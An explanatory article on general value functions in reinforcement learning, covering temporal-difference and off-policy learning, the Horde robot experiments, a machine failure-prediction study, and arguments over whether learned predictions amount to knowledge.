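# General value functions: how a reinforcement learning agent can represent knowledge as predictions and judge their certainty

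## Background: learning to predict from experience

A general value function (GVF) is a prediction, learned from an artificial agent's own experience, of how much of a signal will accumulate if the agent behaves in a given way. The signal can be anything the agent senses, such as the current its motors draw or the light falling on a sensor. GVFs come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and observing what follows. They are also the basis for a proposal that a large enough collection of such predictions, kept up to date, could amount to what an agent knows about its world.

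White (2015), in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, used everyday examples to argue for the proposal. To know that your keys are in the desk is to predict that you would see them if you opened the drawer, and to know about a chair is to predict that you could sit on it if you tried. An agent can check such knowledge itself, by acting and comparing what happens with what it predicted. A database of facts instead relies on people or logical rules to keep it consistent, which gets harder as the database grows. Predictive knowledge should therefore scale better, but White conceded that this was still largely an untested hypothesis.

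Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, added the claim that an agent must assess its own predictions before it can explain its decisions to anyone else. Their paper is a perspective piece that draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment. Together, the two proposals raise the questions of whether an agent's knowledge can consist of predictions that it learns, checks and rates for itself, and whether that makes its decisions explainable. The first could be true without the second, since an agent could hold accurate and well-rated predictions that no person can understand.

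### Agent, state and policy

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, divides the world into an agent, which learns and chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each discrete time step, the agent receives a description of its situation and picks an action. One step later it receives a number, the reward, and a description of its new situation. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible in the long run. Anything the agent cannot change at will counts as environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors, so a robot that learns how fast its battery drains is learning about its environment.

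One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. The *state* is the information the agent uses to choose an action. Ideally it contains everything about the past that affects the future, a condition known as the Markov property. The robot's state has only two values, battery high and battery low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue the robot.

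A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy for the can-collecting robot might include recharging with probability 0.9 and waiting with probability 0.1 when the battery is low.

### Return, discount and value

The *return*, G, is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards counting for less. The *discount*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less:

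G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 followed by zeros give a return of 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62. The discount keeps the sum finite when the rewards never stop. For example, an endless run of 1s gives a return of 10 at the same γ. The discount also determines how much later rewards count, from not at all when γ = 0 to more as γ increases. At γ = 0.9, the tenth reward still counts for about 0.39 of its size.

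An agent cannot know the return until the rewards have arrived. The *value function*, v(s), gives the average return expected from state s if the agent follows a particular policy. For example, suppose a golfer always uses a putter and gets a reward of −1 for each stroke, with no discounting. The value of a spot on the course is then minus the number of putts needed to hole the ball from there, so it is −1 on the green and −2 just beyond it.

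The return now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step, so the value of a state equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the state that follows. This relation is called the Bellman equation. Sutton and Barto apply it to an agent that moves at random over a small grid with γ = 0.9. One special cell gives a reward of 10 and moves the agent to a cell on the bottom edge, where bumping into the boundary gives a reward of −1 each time. The landing cell has a value of −1.3, so the special cell has a value of 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3), or about 8.8, which is less than its immediate reward. A value function is always defined for a particular way of behaving, so an agent that steered away from the edge would have different values on the same grid.

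Nothing in these definitions requires the accumulating number to be a reward. A GVF puts another signal in its place.

### Temporal-difference learning

An agent has to estimate its value function from experience. With Monte Carlo methods, the agent follows the policy, records the return after each visit to a state, and averages the returns for each state. It learns nothing from an episode until the episode ends, so these methods are poorly suited to a robot whose work has no natural end.

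Temporal-difference (TD) learning adjusts predictions by comparing each one with the next. Samuel's 1959 checkers program used a similar method, but Sutton (1988) was the first to study it on its own and prove formal results about it, in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*. Sutton gives the example of a weatherman who forecasts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he gives a 50% chance, and on Tuesday 75%. A TD learner raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is in, whereas a conventional learner waits until Saturday to change it.

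The simplest version, TD(0), works like this. The agent is in state s and holds an estimate v(s). It acts, receives a signal r, arrives in state s′ and looks up its estimate there. It then computes the TD error, δ:

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

Finally it moves the old estimate by a fraction of that error, where the fraction is the step size, α:

v(s) ← v(s) + αδ

Suppose that v(s) = 4, the signal is 1, γ = 0.9 and v(s′) = 5. The signal plus the discounted next prediction is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so δ = 5.5 − 4 = 1.5. With α = 0.1, the new v(s) is 4 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 4.15. If the same transition happened again and v(s′) had not changed, δ would be 1.35 and the estimate would rise to 4.285, closer to 5.5. The steps are small so that the estimate averages over the transitions out of s, which usually differ from one visit to the next.

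The textbook's example of a drive home shows how the two methods differ. A driver leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, stuck behind a truck, the driver expects the trip to take another 10. The TD error for the earlier estimate is 10 + 10 − 15 = 5 minutes, and the driver can learn from it immediately. The trip from the highway exit ends up taking 23 minutes, so the Monte Carlo error is 8 minutes, but the driver can calculate it only after reaching home.

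TD methods "learn a guess from a guess", as Sutton and Barto put it, which is called bootstrapping. Sutton argued that this can work better than learning from the actual outcome, even though the later guess may be wrong. In his example, a player of a board game reaches a new position, which leads to one that long experience has shown to lose 90% of the time, but the player happens to win. Learning from the outcome alone would rate the new position as good, while TD learning would rate it as bad, which is surely the better conclusion. The argument relies on the Markov property, because it assumes that the known position is equally bad however the players reached it. This assumption may not hold for a robot whose sensors miss part of the situation.

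For a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state, TD(0) provably converges to the correct values. When the textbook appeared, no one had proved whether TD(0) or Monte Carlo methods converge faster, though TD(0) usually did in practice on tasks with random outcomes. In the book's test on a five-state random walk, averaged over 100 runs, TD(0) had consistently lower error than Monte Carlo.

### Features, weights and traces

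A table with one entry per state is hopeless for most robots. One of the two robots in White's thesis produces 53 sensor readings about every ten milliseconds, and an agent with input like that may never meet exactly the same state twice. It has to generalise. The usual first step is *linear function approximation*. The agent turns its situation into a list of numbers, the features x, keeps one adjustable weight w for each feature, and predicts by multiplying and adding:

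v(s) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Learning now changes each weight in proportion to its feature: w ← w + αδx. Suppose three features have values 1, 0 and 1, and their weights are 3, 2 and 1, so the prediction is 4. With α = 0.1, the earlier TD error of 1.5 raises the first and third weights by 0.15 each and leaves the second unchanged, so the prediction becomes 4.3. The prediction also changes in any other situation where the first feature is active, including situations the agent has never been in. This lets the agent generalise, but it also means that correcting one prediction can make another less accurate.

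The accuracy of a linear prediction depends heavily on its features. White used tile coding, which lays several offset grids over the range of one or two sensors and switches on one feature per grid, for the tile that contains the current reading. Similar readings share most of their active tiles, so their predictions are similar. The prediction is linear in the weights but can be an irregular function of the raw readings.

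An *eligibility trace* is a fading record of recently active features. TD(λ) applies each TD error to every feature in that record, so one error also corrects the predictions that led up to it. The trace parameter λ sets how slowly the record fades. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step method above, while λ = 1 behaves like a Monte Carlo method.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

So far the agent has been learning about the policy it follows, which is called *on-policy* learning. In *off-policy* learning, the agent follows one policy, the behaviour policy, while it learns about another, the target policy. For example, a robot that roams at random might learn how soon it would hit a wall if it drove straight ahead. Knowledge in White's sense depends on off-policy learning, because you can know that the keys are in the drawer without opening it, and because an agent with a thousand what-if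 predictions cannot act out each one in turn.

Experience gathered under the behaviour policy contains actions in different proportions than the target policy would produce. The standard remedy, importance sampling, weights each step by the probability of its action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. If a robot drives forward half the time but would always drive forward under the target policy, each forward step gets a weight of 2 and every other action a weight of 0. The behaviour policy must have a nonzero probability of taking every action that the target policy might take, because weighting can't make up for experience that never occurred.

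In methods that weight whole returns, this correction makes estimates vary widely, and learning is often slow. The ratios multiply from step to step, so five forward steps in a row have a weight of 32, while one wrong turn gives the whole stretch a weight of zero. More seriously, when an agent combines off-policy learning with bootstrapping and function approximation, the learned weights of ordinary TD methods can grow without limit, as Baird showed with a counterexample in 1995. White used gradient-TD methods, a newer family with convergence guarantees for the linear case.

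### Random outcomes and missing knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is random or because the predictor knows too little. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) calls the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*, and illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. She may be quite certain that the chance of rain is 50%, and more data would not improve that estimate. On another day she may estimate 20% from hardly any data, and more data could well change her estimate.

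Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that a decision-maker can often postpone a choice or gather more information, and that the kind of uncertainty present then matters a great deal. A reinforcement learning agent is often in this position, because its actions determine what data it gets. The distinction may not matter to someone who must decide now on the evidence at hand.

The line between aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty is not firm. Two situations that look alike to a robot with one sensor may be easy to tell apart with a second, so what seemed random was only unknown to the robot. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the terms to an old division between probability as a stable frequency and probability as a degree of belief, and holds that what counts as reducible depends heavily on how one defines knowledge. A more recent review,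 *Machine Learning* (2025), finds that most of the literature uses the terms in broadly the same way, with exceptions, and that in machine learning epistemic uncertainty usually means uncertainty about a model's parameters after training. The division is workable enough for an agent with fixed sensors and features, as long as "irreducible" is taken to mean irreducible for that agent.

A single TD error does not show whether a prediction is wrong. Let the signal be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it does not, with nothing to predict after that. If the chance of rain is 50%, a prediction of 0.5 is correct, but the TD error δ will still be +0.5 or −0.5 every day. A badly trained prediction can produce errors of the same size. Only the average error over many days distinguishes the two, since it approaches zero for a correct prediction but not for a wrong one. Kearney and colleagues observe that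 an agent cannot tell how reliable an estimate is from the estimate alone, and that agents often do not use the TD error in their decisions, even though they compute it at every step.

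## How a general value function poses a question and learns the answer

A value function is an answer to a question about the future. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) observed that this answer depends as much on the reward as on the policy. They let the experimenter choose the policy, the reward and the rule for when to stop adding up reward, so that the experimenter can write many different questions about one stream of experience.

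### The question functions

In Horde, four *question functions* define a GVF:

- the target policy π, which is the way of behaving that the prediction is about
- the termination function γ, which gives the probability of carrying on after arrival in each state, so that the prediction stops there with probability 1 − γ
- the reward function r, which is the amount that each step adds to the total
- the terminal-reward function z, which is a further amount that the stop itself adds

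If the prediction stops after T steps, the return is

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T + z_T

The GVF is the average return for an agent that starts in state s, takes action a and follows π from then on:

q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) = E[G | s, a, π, γ]

Here E is the average over everything that might happen, including when the stop occurs. For an agent playing a game, if r = 0 and the terminal reward z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the GVF is the usual value of a position. If r = 1 and z = 0, it is the average number of moves left in the game.

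The stop is hypothetical and doesn't interrupt anything. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, a racer's spouse cares less about when the race ends than about when the racer comes home for dinner, which is a different stopping rule for the same sequence of events.

White needs only three question functions: π, γ and the cumulant c. The terminal reward becomes part of the cumulant, c = r + (1 − γ)z, since the prediction stops in a state with probability 1 − γ. The definition is then

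v(s; π, γ, c) = E_π[c₁ + γ₁c₂ + γ₁γ₂c₃ + …]

where c₁ and γ₁ belong to the next state, c₂ and γ₂ to the one after it, and so on. This gives the same average as before. The cumulant c₂, for instance, counts only if the prediction did not stop one step earlier, which has probability γ₁. The Bellman equation keeps its form too. If c and γ′ are the cumulant and the discount on arrival in the next state, s′, then

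v(s) = E_π[c + γ′v(s′)]

TD learning therefore works as it does for reward, except that the discount can now change from step to step.

The definition also provides a standard of accuracy, because the learned approximation should match the value of the GVF. Whether an accurate prediction counts as knowledge is a separate question.

### How far ahead a prediction looks

With a constant γ, a prediction extends 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead on average, for the same reason that a fair die takes six rolls on average to show a three. At γ = 0.98, that is 50 steps, or about 5 seconds for a robot that takes a step every 100 milliseconds.

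Readings beyond the horizon still count toward the return, and one 10 seconds away is weighted by about 0.13. Because the return is a sum, a light sensor that stays at 200 has a return of 200 × 50 = 10,000. Multiplying the prediction by 1 − γ puts it back on the sensor's scale.

### Counting the steps to an obstacle

Suppose a robot needs to predict how many steps it can drive before it hits an obstacle. The target policy is to always drive forward. The cumulant is 1 on every step, so the total is the number of steps. The discount is 0 on contact and 1 everywhere else, so the count stops at the obstacle.

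From one step away, the robot collects a cumulant of 1 and arrives where γ = 0, so the value is 1. From two steps away the value is 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and from three steps away it is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3.

With TD(0), the estimate next to the obstacle gets close to its true value first, and the others follow as the estimates ahead of them improve. In this example, every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the robot repeatedly drives at the obstacle from three steps away. After one run, the estimates at three, two and one steps away are all 0.5. After two runs they are 1, 1 and 0.75, and after three runs they are 1.5, 1.375 and 0.875.

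A discount of 1 works here only because driving forward always ends at an obstacle. Without an obstacle, the count would be infinite.

Other choices of π, c and γ give quite different questions. In the table below, the questions about power and temperature come from *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time* (Modayil, White and colleagues), and the rest come from Horde.

| Question | Policy π | Cumulant c | Discount γ |
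|---|---|---|---|
| How many steps until I reach an obstacle? | Always drive forward | 1 | 0 once the front proximity sensor passes a threshold, otherwise 1 |
| How many steps until my wheel stops? | Always stop | 1 | 0 once the wheel's speed falls below a threshold, otherwise 1 |
| How much motor power will I use before the light sensor saturates? | Current behaviour | Current × voltage, summed over three motors | 0 at saturation, otherwise 0.95 |
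| How hot will the motor be when the light sensor saturates? | Current behaviour | (1 − γ) × motor temperature | 0 at saturation, otherwise 0.95 |
| How do I get the most light soon? | The action with the highest estimate | Front light reading | 0.9 |

The formal version of a question can easily differ from its wording, as the temperature question shows. With γ = 0.95, the prediction has a 5% chance of stopping on each step before the light saturates, so the correct value is a mixture of the temperature at saturation and earlier temperatures.

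In the light question, the learner also has to learn the policy. The GVF gives a value for each action, and the policy picks the action with the highest value. Sutton and colleagues call this type of learner a *control demon*, and they call a learner with a fixed target policy a *prediction demon*.

### Why ordinary off-policy learning can diverge

The question functions determine the correct value. How close a learner gets to it in the long run depends on the *answer functions*, which in Horde are the features x, the behaviour policy b and the trace parameter λ. Two learners with the same question but different features may settle on different predictions.

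A learner that uses the wrong algorithm may never converge. For example, an agent might have two states, A and B, and a single weight w. The feature is 1 in A and 2 in B, so the predictions are w and 2w. The cumulant is always 0, so the correct weight is 0. Under the target policy, the agent always goes from A to B, and the prediction ends on the next step. Under the behaviour policy, the agent stays in A nine times out of ten, so moving to B has an importance weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and staying in A has an importance weight of 0.

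Let w = 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. On the move from A to B, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and the update adds 0.1 × 10 × 8 = 8, so w rises to 18. On the step out of B, the error is 0 − 36 = −36. The update adds 0.1 × (−36) × 2 = −7.2, which leaves w at 10.8. Every such trip multiplies w by 1.08, so w grows without limit.

If the agent had followed the target policy instead, the move to B would have had a weight of 1. Over the same trip, w would have risen from 10 to 10.8 and then fallen to 6.48, toward the correct value.

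Generalisation and bootstrapping together cause the problem. Raising the prediction in A also raises the prediction in B, which then becomes the target for A. On-policy, updates in B are frequent enough to bring the weight back down, but off-policy, updates in A outweigh them ten to one.

### The GQ(λ) update, line by line

Horde's demons learn with GQ(λ), a gradient-TD method that Maei and Sutton published in 2010. Each demon has weights w, a second set of weights h and an eligibility trace e, all starting at zero. In the lines below, x holds the features of the current state and action, and a dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results.

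1. x̄ = Σₐ π(a | s′) x(s′, a)
2. δ = c + γ′(w · x̄) − w · x
3. e ← x + γλρe
4. w ← w + α[δe − γ′(1 − λ)(h · e)x̄]
5. h ← h + αₕ[δe − (h · x)x]

Line 1 averages the features of the next state over the actions that the target policy might take there. The robot's actual next action doesn't affect this average, so a demon can learn about the target policy from a single step even if the robot then stops following that policy.

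Line 2 is the familiar TD error, with the averaged features supplying the next prediction.

Line 3 updates the trace by decaying the old trace by γλ, multiplying it by the importance-sampling ratio ρ = π(a | s)/b(a | s), and adding the current features. If the target policy would never take the latest action, ρ is 0 and the old trace is erased, because what happens now is no longer evidence about earlier predictions. The current features are added unscaled because the current prediction is about the value of the latest action itself.

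Line 4 updates the weights. The term δe alone would be the ordinary TD(λ) update, which treats the next prediction as a fixed target. But changing w also changes the next prediction, and the other term corrects for this effect.

Line 5 updates h, which the correction uses. With λ = 0, the trace is x and the update becomes h ← h + αₕ(δ − h · x)x. This trains h · x to predict the TD error from the current features.

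White's derivation shows where the second set of weights comes from. Gradient-TD methods reduce the mean squared projected Bellman error (MSPBE):

MSPBE = E[δe]ᵀ E[xxᵀ]⁻¹ E[δe]

The factor E[δe] is the average TD update, and the middle factor accounts for features that overlap or differ in scale. Ordinary TD moves the weights in the direction of the average update, which leads away from the answer in the two-state example. Gradient-TD moves them in a direction that makes the average update smaller. The slope of the MSPBE contains a product of averages, which an agent can't estimate from a single sample, so the agent uses h to keep a running estimate of part of that product.

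This protection is limited because the MSPBE can reach zero while the predictions are still wrong, if the features are too coarse to represent the true values. The MSPBE also gives little weight to states that the robot seldom visits. In return, the computation per step grows only in proportion to the number of features, which makes it practical to run a large number of demons.

### Many demons on one stream of experience

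At each step, Horde computes the features once and passes them to all the demons, together with the action and the new sensor readings. Each demon then updates its own weights independently of the others, so the work is easy to divide among processors.

A behaviour policy matches a target policy only occasionally, and usually not for long. Off-policy learning uses these short stretches of matching behaviour. White gives the example of driving home along a road that also leads to the store. The first part of the trip provides evidence about how long it takes to get to the store, even though the driver never goes there.

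A demon can also use what other demons have learned. Suppose one demon learns the probability that a few seconds of random movement will trigger the bump sensor, which is a workable definition of being near an obstacle. A second demon can then learn the answer to "If I follow this wall to its end, will I be near an obstacle?" The second demon's γ is 1 along the wall and 0 at the end, and its cumulant is (1 − γ) times the first demon's highest estimate over the available actions. Its target policy might come from a control demon that has learned to follow walls.

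The agent can also include a demon's output among its features for the next step, which makes the prediction part of the agent's description of its state. Both uses of predictions carry risk. A bad prediction used to define another demon's question can lead that demon to learn an accurate answer to the wrong question, while a bad prediction used as a feature can make a demon's answer less accurate.

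### The Critterbot experiments

Sutton and colleagues tried Horde on the Critterbot, a custom-built robot with three wheels and a tail. The robot can drive into walls for hours without damage. Its sensors measure light, heat, infrared, magnetic fields and sound, and the state of its motors and batteries. These readings are hard to model by hand. For example, the magnetometer may react to computers running in the next room.

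The simplest test was the obstacle question from the table above. The robot cycled between driving forward, reversing and resting, with time steps of about 30 milliseconds. A single demon learned from 26 features, one for each region of the front infrared sensor's range. Sutton and colleagues found that, for three bands of sensor readings, its predictions closely matched the number of steps the robot then took to reach the wall. The test involved only one sensor and one wall, but it showed that the method worked on a physical robot.

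The stopping question was a better test of adaptation. The robot alternated between spinning at full speed and resting, while a demon with eight features predicted how many steps the wheel would take to stop. The experimenters started the robot on carpet, suspended it in the air after visit 338 to the high-speed region, and put it on a wood floor after visit 534. Each time, the prediction moved to the new stopping time. The demon had no feature for the type of floor, so it couldn't keep separate answers for carpet and wood and had to relearn whenever the surface changed. Its constant step size allowed it to do this.

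To test off-policy learning, the team had eight control demons each learn to maximise a different sensor reading. The robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random, with a 50% bias towards repeating its last action. All eight demons learned from the same 100,000 steps of 100 milliseconds (a little under three hours), with γ = 0.98. Periodically, the experimenters switched learning off and had each demon control the robot for 250 steps, ten times from each of three starting angles. By the end, all eight policies were close to optimal. One demon turned the robot until the sensor on its tail faced the nearest object, and another kept it spinning to maximise wheel speed.

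A single demon that controlled the robot while it learned needed about 25,000 steps to become similarly competent. Training eight this way, one after another, would have taken about 200,000 steps, so parallel learning halved the time. Sutton and colleagues argue that the same stream of data could have trained thousands or millions more demons. That seems right for policies whose behavior occurs during random spinning, but data from spinning contains no information about driving across the room.

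In the last experiment the robot moved around its pen, choosing at random among 27 combinations of wheel speeds for 61,200 steps (about 8.5 hours), with a bright light on one side near the floor. A control demon then learned to maximise the front light reading by making two passes over the recorded data. When the experimenters put the robot in the middle of the pen, facing away from the light, it typically turned at once and drove towards it. The light readings, averaged over seven runs, were far higher than under random behaviour. The experiment shows that a demon can learn a purposeful policy from random behaviour, but not that it can do so in real time, because this demon learned from a recording.

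### Thousands of predictions in real time

Each of these experiments had its own features, step sizes and behaviour policy. Nobody could tune thousands of demons that way, so Modayil and colleagues used the same features and settings for all their predictions.

The robot followed the walls of its pen for 3 hours and 20 minutes, with ten time steps a second. It learned 2,160 predictions at once, predicting each signal at horizons of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. Of these predictions, 212 were about its 53 sensors, and the other 1,948 were about 487 features chosen at random from a list of 6,065. At any moment, 457 of the 6,065 features were active. Ordinary TD(λ) was enough because all the predictions were about the policy that the robot was following. A laptop completed each cycle in 55 milliseconds, within the 100 available.

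To compare sensors with different scales, the team divided each squared error by the variance of the returns. A score of 0 means perfect prediction, and 1 is the score of the best constant guess. Every one of the 2,160 predictions ended below 1, and most of the improvement came in the first 30 minutes. Beating a constant is a weak test, but the team also examined one prediction in detail, the light reading over 8 seconds. By the end, its error was nearly the same as that of the best fixed weights computed from the full recording, and lower than that of a standard forecasting model based on the last 300 light readings.

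In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2018) had a robot learn predictions about policies it was not following. They combined five constant policies (forward, reverse, turn either way, stop) with 53 sensors and three discounts to get 795 predictions. The robot behaved at random for 7.3 hours, and each learning cycle took 45 milliseconds. Every 5 seconds on average, the experimenters suspended learning and had the robot follow one of the five policies for 5 seconds, to compare the predictions with what happened. The average error finished below 1, and no prediction diverged.

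Some predictions diverged in earlier runs, which used larger step sizes for w and smaller ones for h. Gradient-TD methods therefore still need sensible step sizes, despite their convergence guarantee.

The tests took up half of the robot's time and would have become impossible with many more policies. For the final experiment, White and colleagues generated 1,000 random target policies and learned one prediction about each, with horizons of up to 2 seconds. A desktop computer kept up, taking 85 milliseconds per cycle. Instead of running tests, they tracked progress with a running estimate of the MSPBE. The estimate fell as the robot learned, and in the smaller experiments it had followed the measured error fairly well. But they did not check the 1,000 predictions against what the robot would have experienced under those policies, so the result is stronger evidence of speed than of accuracy.

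### GVFs compared with a world model

Robots more commonly look ahead with a *world model*, which predicts the next observation from the current one and a chosen action. To look further, the robot feeds each predicted observation back into the model until it reaches the moment of interest. Modayil and colleagues mention an autonomous helicopter whose controller simulated its flight two seconds ahead this way.

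Such a simulation needs more computation the further ahead it goes. At ten steps a second, looking 8 seconds ahead takes 80 runs of the model, and if outcomes are random, the robot has to repeat the whole simulation many times to get an average. The corresponding GVF takes one multiplication and addition over the features, the same as for a prediction about the next tenth of a second. The computation needed to learn it doesn't depend on the horizon either, though White notes that a longer prediction may still need more data.

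A collection of GVFs needs more weights as the number of questions grows, whereas a single simulation covers every sensor at once. The 2,160 predictions on the wall-following robot needed about 13 million weights in total.

The greater difference between a model and a GVF is in which questions they can answer. With an accurate model, a robot can evaluate a plan that nobody had in mind when the model was trained. A GVF covers only its own policy, cumulant and discount, so a new question needs a new demon and fresh learning. A GVF also gives only an average, while repeated simulations with a model show the range of outcomes. Even some simple questions are hard to express as GVFs. White concedes that GVFs offer no efficient way to predict the exact value of a signal at a fixed future moment, because a constant discount mixes the value at that moment with the values around it.

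Modayil and colleagues accept that the predictions in their main experiment were more limited than those of a simulation. They suggest that GVFs with event-based stopping, terminal rewards and arbitrary target policies may cover all the interesting extended predictions that a one-step model can provide, but they did not test this. The two approaches overlap, since a set of GVFs that predict every feature with γ = 0 is a one-step model.

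GVFs seem better suited to questions that are known in advance and always need an up-to-date answer, such as whether the robot can stop before it reaches the wall. An accurate model is more useful for working out what to do in a new situation. Modayil and colleagues point out that engineers often lack such a model before they send a robot underwater or into a disaster area. However, they did not run a world model on the same robot to compare its accuracy, so their argument for GVFs rests on practical advantages.

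### Predicting when and how a machine will fail

*General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (Yan, Sarabi and colleagues, 2026) applies the robot's obstacle question to a machine, treating failure as the obstacle. The machine's remaining useful life is a GVF with a cumulant of 1 per operating cycle and a discount that drops to 0 at failure. To predict the cause of failure, the paper defines one GVF for each failure mode. Its cumulant is 1 on the step where the machine fails in that mode and 0 otherwise, so with γ = 1 its value is the probability that the machine will eventually fail that way. There are no actions to choose, and the predictions are about the machine as it operates.

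TD learning is attractive because it can use incomplete records. The standard approach trains a network on the true remaining life at each moment. This amounts to a Monte Carlo method and requires records that run to failure, but most maintenance records end earlier. A TD learner can take any fragment of a record and form a training target by adding the number of cycles it covers to the network's prediction of the remaining life at its end.

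To predict remaining life, Yan and colleagues used a discount of 0.995 rather than 1, which keeps the values from exceeding 200. A machine with exactly 100 cycles left then has a value of about 79, so they convert the network's output back into cycles. Their conversion formula is exact only when the time of failure is certain.

They first tested the method on simulated machines with two failure modes, using 600 for training and validation and another 600 for testing. With complete records, the TD predictions were off by 6.2% of a machine's monitored lifetime on average. The same network trained by Monte Carlo was off by 7.2%, and a method that first condenses the sensors into a single health index by 13.7%. TD was also better at identifying the failure mode, with an F1 score of 0.85 against 0.79. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

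The other test used C-MAPSS, a NASA benchmark of simulated turbofan engines. Its four subsets differ in how many operating conditions and fault types they include. Besides the complete records, Yan and colleagues tried short anonymous segments, most of which did not include a failure. The table gives the average error in predicted remaining life as a percentage of the engine's lifetime.

| Subset | TD, complete records | Monte Carlo, complete records | TD, 10% of segments | Monte Carlo, 10% of segments |
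|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001: one condition, one fault | 22.4 | 28.3 | 22.8 | 41.0 |
| FD002: six conditions, one fault | 21.8 | 22.3 | 25.7 | 63.3 |
| FD003: one condition, two faults | 21.2 | 28.7 | 24.8 | 65.3 |
| FD004: six conditions, two faults | 20.1 | 21.8 | 24.4 | 61.8 |

With complete records, TD had a modest advantage over Monte Carlo, and on FD001 the health index did slightly better than either, at 21.1%. With fragments, TD lost little accuracy, while the Monte Carlo errors more than doubled on three of the four subsets, because that network could learn only from the few segments that ended in failure. This is good evidence that learning from incomplete records is useful, but weaker evidence of how TD would compare with other methods designed for scarce labels, which the study did not include.

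The failure-mode results are weaker. On complete engine records, TD and Monte Carlo performed about equally well, with F1 scores of about 0.92 on FD003 and 0.71 on FD004. TD did better on fragments of the engine data, but both methods were close to chance on fragments from the simulated machines. C-MAPSS has no failure-mode labels, so Yan and colleagues sorted the engines' sensor histories into two clusters and scored the predictions against those. They also had to train separate models for remaining life and failure mode on complete engine records, because the trace setting that worked best for remaining life made the failure-mode predictions worse.

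Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they chose settings by their error on the test engines, which probably makes all the C-MAPSS figures somewhat optimistic. They applied the same rule to every method, so this choice is unlikely to explain the wide gap on fragments. A trial on maintenance records from real engines would be more informative than a further gain on the benchmark.

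## When a learned prediction counts as knowledge

In Horde, Sutton and colleagues treat the value function as the question and the function that a demon learns as its answer. They count the demon's knowledge as accurate to the extent that the two match, so a prediction can be more or less true. If a robot would take 12 steps on average to reach the wall, a prediction of 11.5 is nearly true and a prediction of 30 is badly wrong. A prediction's truth depends only on what the robot would sense if it behaved in a certain way, so nobody has to label anything as a wall.

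This account does not specify when an agent is entitled to rely on a prediction. It also depends on comparing the prediction with the correct value, which the agent never observes.

### Truth without justification

In *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, Kearney and Pilarski (2019) compare GVFs with a traditional definition of knowledge from epistemology. On this definition, you know something if you believe it, it is true, and you have a justification for believing it. Someone who believes that the moon is made of cheese doesn't know what the moon is made of, because the belief is false. Someone who guesses the way to a café and happens to be right doesn't know the way either, because a lucky guess has no justification.

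Horde's standard requires a prediction to be true but requires nothing comparable to justification. A GVF that outputs random numbers will occasionally be exactly right, and on those steps its prediction is as true as a well-trained GVF's. The obvious fix is to require reliability, counting a prediction as knowledge only if it is accurate over many steps.

Kearney and Pilarski argue that reliability is not enough to make a prediction knowledge, using a problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman published in 1976. A driver sees a barn and correctly believes it is one, but the district is full of painted barn fronts that would have fooled him. He identifies barns reliably across the country as a whole but not in this district, and no fact determines which area should count. Similarly, a GVF has a definite accuracy over any given set of states, but the agent's data do not determine which set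 is the right one. A real robot cannot feasibly test the GVF in every possible state.

An engineer can often choose the set by asking where the robot will be when it uses the prediction. An agent that has to pick its own predictions before it knows what they will be used for can't choose the set this way.

Kearney and Pilarski illustrate the problem with two predictions of the elbow angle of a robotic arm that a person was controlling. Both predictions used γ = 0.99, which corresponds to about 2.5 seconds, and the same learning method and settings, but different features. The first rose and fell before the angle did, while the second only followed the angle. The second had the lower error, from moment to moment and over the whole trial. It is therefore the truer prediction by Horde's standard, although it adds nothing to the elbow sensor's current reading.

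The example clearly shows that a prediction can be accurate without being useful. It is less clear that the follower lacks justification, since a slowly changing angle is a decent guide to its own value in the near future. Kearney and Pilarski do not define justification for GVFs in a way that would settle this, but they suggest that signals from inside the learning process might provide justification.

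### The argument from signs

*Making Meaning* (Kearney and Oxton, 2019) questions whether predictions can give an agent an ontology, a set of categories and objects into which it divides the world. The paper draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who analysed a sign as a relation between an object, a signifier and an interpretation. For example, smoke over a forest is a signifier, the fire is its object, and a hiker's conclusion that people are camping there is an interpretation.

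Interpreting a sign requires three things, which Kearney and Oxton call Sensation, Perception and Generality. Sensation is the raw input, such as the hiker's sight of smoke. Perception connects one sensation with another, so that smoke makes the hiker think of fire. Generality applies a general concept to the case at hand, as when the hiker decides that this smoke comes from a campfire rather than a lightning strike.

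An agent's raw observations provide Sensation. A GVF provides Perception, because its value relates what the agent senses and does to the signal the GVF predicts. But Kearney and Oxton find nothing in a GVF that provides Generality. A GVF's value combines all the agent's experience of situations with the same features, so the agent can't use it to tell that the wall it just hit is the same one it hit 10 and 100 steps ago.

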